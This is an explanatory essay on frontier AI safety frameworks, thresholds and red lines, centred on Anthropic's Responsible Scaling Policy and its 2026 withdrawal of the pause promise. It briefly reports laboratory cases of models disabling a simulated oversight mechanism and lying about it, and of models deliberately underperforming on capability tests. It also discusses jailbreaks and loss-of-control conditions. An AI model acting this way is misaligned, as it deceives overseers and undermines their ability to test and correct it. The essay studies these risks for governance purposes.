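# Safety protocols and red lines for preventing catastrophe from powerful AI models

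## What safety protocols and red lines are, and why they might work

In AI, a safety protocol is a written rule, adopted in advance, that requires a particular response if an AI model shows a specified sign of danger. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and other companies, governments and groups of scientists have since written their own. A company's published protocol is usually called a frontier safety framework. It covers frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time, and deals with catastrophe rather than everyday faults such as wrong answers. A red line is stricter. It is a use, behaviour or outcome that its supporters want to rule out whatever the benefit.

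"Catastrophe" has no agreed definition. The British government's National Risk Register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The American emergency agency FEMA refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" without giving a number. Both definitions appear in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the company protocols, sets no figure in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), but he offers the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. That is roughly ten thousand times the British threshold. People who all want to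 prevent catastrophe may therefore want quite different rules, and lawmakers have added their own definitions.

The Frontier Model Forum reserves these protocols for large harms that also meet three conditions. The model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do, there is a credible path to the harm happening, and it could happen too fast, or be too hard to reverse, for anyone to respond afterwards. The last condition matters most. When harm builds up from many small incidents, society can notice and respond, and Karnofsky thinks this may work better than a commitment made in advance.

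### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse. Few people know how to make a biological or chemical weapon, and fewer still want to. The Carnegie Endowment primer cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. A model that could replace an expert adviser would extend that ability to anyone with access to it. Similarly, a model that finds software weaknesses and writes the code to exploit them could let mediocre hackers attack several critical systems at once.

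Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, identifies three conditions for it. The system must have certain capabilities, such as deceiving people and evading monitoring, a propensity to use them against its developers' or users' intentions, and a setting that gives it enough access and permissions to do damage. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

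The third route is automated AI research, in which AI models do the research and engineering that produces the next models. This need not harm anyone directly, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that fully automating the research could leave less time to deal with every other risk and make development too fast for oversight to keep up. A company that tests its models every few months assumes that they won't change too much between tests, which may not hold if research is automated.

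### The parts of a protocol

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine components that recur across twelve company policies. These can be condensed into six parts, in order: threat model, threshold, evaluation, safeguard, decision and outside check. Karnofsky's example of a weapons protocol illustrates the sequence.

A threat model describes who could do what harm with an AI model, and how. Karnofsky imagines a would-be terrorist with a college education but no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. A model crosses the resulting threshold when its advice would give such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

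A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached a red line. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and compare how many in each group succeed in making a weapon. Evaluators can't run this experiment because it could produce real weapons. Instead, they can use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel to learn where advice matters most. More often, they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably not a competent weapons adviser, but a model that does well may or may not be one.

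A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, and they may not have. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

Safeguards have to hold against both users and thieves. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and monitoring, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. Thieves are a threat because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove its refusal training. Karnofsky's protocol therefore requires that a determined user should reliably fail to get the advice and that a terrorist group should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't promise either with present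 technology. The risk that remains despite these safeguards is called the residual risk.

The company decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that companies apply in turn. The first is whether the model would be dangerous without safeguards, and the second is whether it is acceptable with them. Companies disagree about what "acceptable" should be measured against. Some use a fixed baseline; OpenAI, for example, compares a model's help to novice weapon-makers with the tools available in 2021. This can put a careful company at a disadvantage to careless rivals. Others look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. That approach allows what the forum calls "risk creep", in which each release is only slightly worse than the last, so none crosses the threshold.

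The last of the six parts is a check by someone other than the developer, such as an auditor, a regulator, or at the least a board of directors. An outsider may examine the test results or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This part is the least developed. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable, and no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks.

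### Conditions, prohibitions and where to put the threshold

Most company protocols are built from if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, or we stop". A company may still release a model that crosses the threshold, provided the safeguards are ready. A red line, by contrast, applies no matter how good the safeguards are. An example is a rule that no AI system may launch nuclear weapons on its own authority.

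With an if-then commitment, somebody must judge whether the safeguards are good enough, usually the company that wants to release the model. A red line doesn't require that judgement, but people must agree where to draw it and then find a way to enforce it. Bengio and colleagues name consensus and enforceability as the weak points of the approach. In practice, an if-then commitment also works as a prohibition until somebody knows how to build the required safeguard. People use the terms loosely, too. According to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors recommended in *Science* if-then commitments that take effect when "red-line capabilities" appear in a frontier system, which makes the red line the trigger of a conditional rule.

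The "if" can refer to several things besides capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold. The closer a threshold is to actual harm, the harder it is to measure. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is easy to measure. But better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, and many large models are harmless, so the forum recommends using compute only as a first filter. A capability threshold is something the model can do, such as explaining clearly how to synthesise a lethal and transmissible pathogen. An outcome threshold is based on an intolerable result, and is met if the model would uniquely enable some scenario that leads to it.

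A risk threshold is defined by the probability and size of the harm itself, much as aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Risk is what people ultimately care about, but frontier AI has no accident record from which to estimate it, and how a system might fail is not well understood. Most companies have therefore settled on capability thresholds, which are a sensible compromise but don't account for context. A model with the same capabilities poses a different risk when ten million strangers can use it than when only ten vetted researchers can.

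### The case for committing in advance

The most distinctive argument for if-then commitments is that people can accept them while disagreeing about what AI will be able to do. Suppose one person expects that within two years a model will be able to coach a novice through building a weapon, and another expects that no such model will ever exist. They will not agree on what to do today, but they can agree on what should happen if the model appears. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the first person expects the commitment to bring serious safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little beyond some testing. The argument is good, but the two can still disagree about where the threshold lies and whether a test has shown that a model crossed it.

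Safety protocols also help companies prepare. A company that has promised strong security for models above a threshold, and has forecast when it will reach that threshold, can work backwards to a hiring plan. Anthropic reported that its security and misuse teams had to recruit heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. The promise also helps evaluators decide what to test for, since they could otherwise measure almost anything.

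Commercial pressure is another reason to write the rule early. A company that waits until the model is finished will decide with a launch date set, rivals close behind and investors watching. People who write the rule two years earlier have less to lose by making it strict. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point when it warns that without predefined thresholds safety decisions "may become more ad hoc". An early promise makes it more embarrassing to go ahead, but does not make it less profitable. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky doubts that voluntary promises will hold companies back once large profits are in sight, and he expects the framework to need regulation in the long run, and probably international coordination. He even suggests that early commitments include an escape clause that would let a company set its promise aside if a rival outside the scheme came close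 to building more capable models.

Some critics think the whole approach gives away too much. If-then commitments permit development right up to the threshold, and the LessWrong post on existential risk carries the blunt objection that this means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Another post there, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, asks what triggers a sensible person would have written in 2020. One of them would have been AI that shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour; models have since met or nearly met such triggers, the post argues, so companies should pause now. Nobody signed those commitments in 2020, so nobody has broken them. Still, the thought experiment picks out a real weakness. If people write the threshold only when models are already near it, they will be tempted to put it just beyond whatever the current models do. (A defender could answer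 that a 2020 trigger as loose as "looks deceptive" would have halted the field over a contrived laboratory demonstration, and that a good threshold has to be tied to actual danger.)

### Rough drafts or rigorous science

All of this assumes that someone can write a decent protocol, and the first ones were openly provisional. OpenAI marked its framework "Beta", and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described its own as exploratory. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends this approach, arguing that AI companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them with use. Mature risk management took decades to develop in other industries, and some of the evidence needed for AI, such as studies of models that clearly pose the danger, can't be gathered until those models exist.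 He argues that the realistic alternative to a vague early commitment is no commitment, because nobody has a rigorous one to offer. He therefore wants critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it ever resolves the open questions it lists. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

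The AI frameworks look less rigorous than conventional risk management. The American nuclear regulator quantifies the risk of damage to a reactor core, and a drug company generally has to show in trials what its drug does before selling it. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power and do not fully align with international risk management standards. They also cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, which found that the companies had fulfilled them unevenly.

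I think Karnofsky is right that waiting for nuclear-grade rigour would in practice have meant having no rules in the meantime. But the analogy with software products is weaker than it looks. An app can be released early because its failures do little harm and the next version fixes them, whereas these protocols exist to prevent harms that may be sudden and irreversible. A company can also revise its protocol to make it looser, as it learns more or comes under competitive pressure, and Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause that it had made in its first policy.

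### How early the alert has to come

A threshold that triggers only once a model is dangerous triggers too late, because tests happen at intervals and safeguards take time to build. Protocols can therefore add an alert threshold, set far enough below the capability threshold to leave time to prepare. The size of this gap can be calculated.

Say that capability doubles every *d* months, that tests come every *t* months, and that safeguards take *s* months to build. In the worst case a developer's models cross the alert level the day after a test. The next test catches this *t* months later, and the safeguards need another *s* months. By then capability has grown by a factor of 2^((t+s)/d). If the safeguards are to be ready by the time capability reaches the threshold *L*, the alert threshold *A* can be no higher than

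A = L / 2^((t+s)/d)

Putting numbers in requires a measure of capability, such as METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is the time a skilled human would need, so it measures how hard the task is, not how long the model runs. Suppose the threshold is 40-hour tasks, about a working week, with tests every three months and four months to build the safeguards. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, capability doubles once in the seven months it could take to detect a crossing and finish the safeguards, so the alert threshold is 20 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. With *d* = 4, the alert threshold falls to about 12 hours.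 If the safeguards then took nine months instead of four, it would fall to 5 hours.

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to effective training compute in its first policy. It planned to test its models at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

The formula's reliability depends on the measurements that go into it. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The 20-hour alert and the 40-hour threshold are both above that limit. The suite also contained no task longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 12-hour alert is within range, but METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in both directions. That is as large as the entire buffer in the seven-month case, so a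 model that scores 20 hours might really be at 40.

Another problem is that the formula treats the doubling time, *d*, as a constant that the developer knows, but automated AI research would shorten it. A buffer calculated from last year's pace would then be too small in the year when it was most needed.

### Five conditions

For a protocol to prevent a catastrophe, five things have to be true at once:

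1. The threshold is in the right place, below the point where serious harm becomes possible.
2. The test detects the crossing.
3. The safeguards work, against clever users and thieves and, where loss of control is the worry, against the model itself.
4. The people in charge keep to the decision under pressure.
5. Rivals are bound too, so that the dangerous model does not simply come from somebody else.

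Several of these conditions are quite likely to hold in any given case, which makes it easy to overestimate the chance that all five hold. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

The five conditions are not really independent. A company that is serious enough to stop is probably also serious about testing, which raises the odds that all five hold. But a strict threshold is harder to honour, especially if rivals have none, which lowers those odds. Treating the conditions as independent still gives a rough sense of how demanding the task is. For the whole protocol to work nine times in ten, each condition would then have to hold about 98 times in a hundred.

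## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic put one new level of safeguards in place under the policy, in May 2025, and dropped the promise in February 2026, before the next level was due. It has published nine versions of the policy, so readers can trace how the company has treated its own rule.

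### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, a scale similar to the biosafety levels that require American laboratories to contain deadlier pathogens more strictly. Level 1 was for models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2, along with other models that could produce some information relevant to biological weapons, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks.

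Anthropic left level 4 undefined. Unlike the pathogens covered by the highest biosafety levels, level-4 models did not yet exist. The company promised only that, before training a level-3 model, it would work out how to recognise a level-4 one.

Each level came with two kinds of safeguard. Containment measures addressed the risk of merely having a model, since thieves might steal it or it might escape during internal use. Deployment measures addressed what users might do with it. Containment at level 3 meant making the weights so hard to steal that criminals would probably fail and states would have to spend heavily. For deployment, the level required automated detection of misuse and a time limit for responding to each new jailbreak. Anthropic would not release a level 3 model until experts had tried hard to get it to help cause a catastrophe and failed.

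Anthropic therefore had to stop training a model if it was about to become too capable for the containment measures. If only the deployment measures were missing, the company had to delay the release. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described this commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

In a footnote, Anthropic addressed the temptation for competing companies to justify their own risks by pointing to rivals. It would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a catastrophic risk from another company's language model would not make the same risk acceptable from Anthropic's. The stated purpose was to avoid a race to the bottom.

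But the promise to pause had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, extended it to any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, while pressing the American government to regulate. From then on the promise to pause was conditional in principle, although only a footnote said so.

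### Small lapses and an important success

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. These lapses were minor, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. But it responded in part by loosening the policy, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the sixfold buffer with an informal estimate of how quickly capabilities would grow. Its reasons were respectable, since the short interval had produced rushed tests and nobody knew how to calculate the buffer with confidence.

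Anthropic made more changes as its models approached level 3. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define tests for each level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the level-3 security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it had to comply.

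The company activated its level-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 later that May. The most important were classifiers, separate AI models that screen both the user's request and the main model's answer and block help with chemical and biological weapons. In the post announcing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to develop them. Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined the company, agrees. He says that making jailbreaks hard required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and that a public commitment got them to cooperate. This is the best evidence that a voluntary protocol can make a company do safety work that competes with other priorities.

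### Why nobody could say whether the biological threshold had been crossed

Anthropic switched on these safeguards as a precaution. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic called the "zone of ambiguity".

The October 2024 version of the policy covered such a situation. Until then, Anthropic had looked for particular warning signs. Under the new version, it had to make a positive case that a model was still well short of a threshold, or else apply the safeguards. This burden of proof is sensible when tests are weak, and it worked as intended in May 2025.

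Better evidence is slow to collect. In one randomised trial, 153 novices worked in a wet laboratory, handling real biological materials. Some had AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were about the same size, four people completed it with AI models and five with only the internet.

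This is mildly reassuring about the models in the trial, since more than nine in ten of the people who used them still failed. But with so few successes, chance could hide a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, which would nearly double the rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result can't be used to judge what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Anthropic, which supported an extensive wet-laboratory trial of its own models' risks, described the results as ambiguous and complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

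The precaution was practical in 2025 because the level-3 safeguards were nearly ready. At the next level, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold and did not know how to build the safeguards required above it, its own policy would have required it to stop.

### What replaced the duty to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy before that could happen, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The company gave three reasons: the tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case that AI was dangerous; the political climate was hostile to regulation; and one company might be unable to build the safeguards at the higher levels. To illustrate the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that RAND's "SL5" standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". This example is weaker support than it seems, because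 the next security standard in the old policy corresponded to RAND's SL4, one step lower, according to Williams and Freund.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives the current versions of three of the policy's four danger signs. The fourth is the automation of AI research.

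| Danger sign | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its level-3 protections, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or stealing it |
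| The model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Extend level-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| The model has enough access and skill to sabotage its developer's work in a way that could lead to catastrophe later | Report on the model's capabilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the level of risk | A strong argument that the model will not do so |

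The old policy had one column. Anthropic has now moved the most demanding future safeguards into the right-hand column, which nobody has promised to carry out, though it did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It also stopped specifying levels above 3, because it considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had none, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

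The remaining duty to pause is in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match its model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with models at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay while it does so.

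These promises don't cover the case of a careless rival close behind, which Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. Both promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model could therefore help a well-funded team develop a new pandemic pathogen without triggering either promise.

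Anthropic remains free to pause, as it made explicit in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in April 2026. In the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

The new policy relies mainly on public disclosure instead of a promise to pause. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. For each threat, the company must estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify it. Anthropic published the first report with version 3.0 of the policy and another in August 2026.

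If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk on the world, and goes ahead partly because its rivals would do so anyway, it must use these reports to compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs. It must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether to go ahead. When the comparison with rivals plays a major part, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. The policy keeps part of the old escape clause, which let Anthropic proceed because of a rival provided that it lobbied for regulation.

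Outside checks are weaker. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would think important. Anthropic's own executives, its board or the trust decide whether that is so. The reviewers would have real power, since they would see an almost complete text and could publish their disagreements. They also cannot have a financial interest in the company. Version 3.2 improved the process by giving the trust the right to demand a review and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed internal access to the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees, although the rest still get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic attributes this to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

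The other new instrument is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, misuse safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and will grade its own progress, but missing one has no automatic consequence. One goal is to build internal tests that find more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug-bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI models to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

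By 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic had met two of its goals. It had launched some "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how its data-retention policies affected its safeguards. Anthropic could meet these goals just by starting projects and writing a report. The bug-bounty goal will be a better test because Anthropic could work hard at it and still fail.

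Williams and Freund say their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative" but that they warmed to it, largely because of the new reports. No other frontier company, they write, gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. They would also have liked firm commitments that would burden Anthropic little, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability.

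### The argument over dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with TIME. He said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The official argument is that total risk depends on all developers. On this view, if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

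Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, makes the same argument, and adds that some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity. He also says the old policy distorted Anthropic's safety work. Because declaring a model above the next threshold might force the company to stop, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below it or that the safeguards were adequate, although he does not think the company made an unreasonable call. The policy also drew effort towards whatever it named. Anthropic worked hard on limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes it difficult to copy a model's very large weights file, and Karnofsky worries that the company neglected dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

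He prefers goals that staff can reach with effort, and he thinks the prospect of embarrassment is enough to make them try. On this view, the promise of a pause added little to the success of the level-3 safeguards.

The critics' first complaint is that people relied on the promise. Some say they made career decisions because of it, or that employees told them the policy would bind the company when it mattered. Karnofsky has asked for specifics about who promised what, and says he has seen few, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. The documents alone support the complaint. Anthropic singled out the pause for praise when it addressed the British government. In May 2025, the opening summary of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate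 safeguards. An ordinary reader would not have guessed that the commitment lapsed if a competitor was careless.

They also argue that a rule binds nobody if its author can rewrite it. Taken literally, this is too strong, since Anthropic built the classifiers because of the policy, and Karnofsky needed about a year to get it changed. But Anthropic's record supports a weaker version of the claim. The company kept the requirements that were manageable, and when one was about to become very burdensome, it changed the requirement, openly and with reasons. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is burdensome, so a year's delay in changing it is not much protection.

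Critics of the case against pausing alone reply that a company is careful because of what it does, so if it matches a careless rival's speed to keep its lead, it is unclear what still makes it careful. Defenders can point to better safeguards and more research at the same speed, which is a fair answer if those decide the outcome. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky expects instead that, with the evidence so ambiguous, Anthropic would look alarmist and lose staff and investors to its rivals.

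Kaplan and Karnofsky are probably right that a short pause by one company in early 2026 would have achieved little. But Anthropic didn't have to give up its promise for that reason, because the escape clause already covered the case of a careless rival. Karnofsky objected that invoking the clause at the last moment would encourage other companies to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Rewriting the policy in advance may encourage the same behavior. Williams and Freund fear that rivals will copy the weaker promises without the Risk Reports. They also point out that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign much harder for regulation than it has.

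### What Anthropic has done since

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to selected customers, and gave up sales to do so. The critics' worst fear, that without the promise the company would release whatever it built, has not come true. None of Anthropic's unilateral commitments required this restriction. Version 3.0 had removed the policy's references to cyber operations, so a model that is dangerous because it can break into computers does not meet any of the policy's thresholds.

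The Mythos decision therefore supports Karnofsky's view that a company with committed staff will sometimes show restraint without a rule. It gives less reassurance about future decisions. A company gives up less by restricting a release than by halting training, because it keeps the model, can use it internally and can go on to build the next one. And since Anthropic made the choice at its own discretion, it can choose differently next time without breaking a promise.

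The biological thresholds are a harder test because Anthropic has to judge for itself whether it has reached them. In a September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, the company reported that it had reached CB-1, the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for new kinds. Reaching CB-1 did not require new safeguards, because the company already had level-3 protections in place.

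The second depends on a definition that Anthropic had changed in May. In February, a model would have crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert backing make weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Since version 3.3, the model has to substitute for scarce expertise, enabling a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes to develop and deploy a new weapon without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise have needed, one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field. The weapon now need only be capable of harm on the scale of Covid-19.

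Anthropic said that the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. The threshold is now stricter because it covers less severe harm, but looser because a model must provide more help to meet it. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work without replacing a specialist the team lacks could have met the February wording but would not meet the present one.

Karnofsky's theory of distortion implies that this finding that CB-2 was not reached deserves more trust than it would have in 2025, because Anthropic now has less reason to fool itself. Crossing CB-2 would now oblige the company only to extend its existing protections and advise policymakers, while the old policy would probably have required security against state hackers and a pause until it was ready. But Anthropic still has customers and regulators to reassure, and the policy does not require an outsider to check the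 finding until the company decides that its models have crossed the threshold for automated research.

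## The Seoul commitments and the company frameworks that followed

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a company achieves little by stopping alone. But Anthropic and its main rivals had all signed a similar promise in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea.

Sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework and set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not mitigate, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported. Taken literally, the promise is strong because it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own threshold, so a company that sets it high enough, or describes it vaguely enough,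 never has to stop developing or releasing a model.

There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

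The signatories came from several continents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

The companies that signed were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Meta published one a week before the summit. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Six others still had not when the research organisation SaferAI assessed the field. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists them as 01.AI, Inflection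 AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed, but neither is among the twelve.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve company frameworks in December 2025. All of them describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven include protection for model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

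The Seoul promise covered halting both deployment and development, and METR counted the two separately. Nine companies gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, gave both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic has since narrowed its commitment. METR's count is also generous, because it recorded whether a company gave a condition, not how firm the condition was. For example, xAI counts as having a condition for halting deployment, although it wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

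Eleven of the twelve companies cover biological or chemical weapons in their frameworks, and nearly all cover cyberattacks, but only about half cover automated AI research. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, concentrates on harms such as malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It explicitly leaves out models that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considers the methods for studying those dangers still immature. They are immature, but rules written in advance are meant to cover dangers that nobody has been able to study properly yet.

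### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, centres on Critical Capability Levels. To define each level, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities the model would need. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google has similar levels for cyberattacks and for manipulation, by which it means systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

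Google sets two levels for automated AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the higher one when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google can use the speed of its own research as evidence of whether a model has reached these levels, because it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does to speed up AI research. With weapons, outsiders might try harder than Google's testers to extract a dangerous ability. Google's approach is sensible, although it means much of the evidence will be inside the company.

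Before first releasing a new frontier model externally, Google tests how close it is to each critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, set a little below the critical level, Google draws up a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may instead move the alert threshold.

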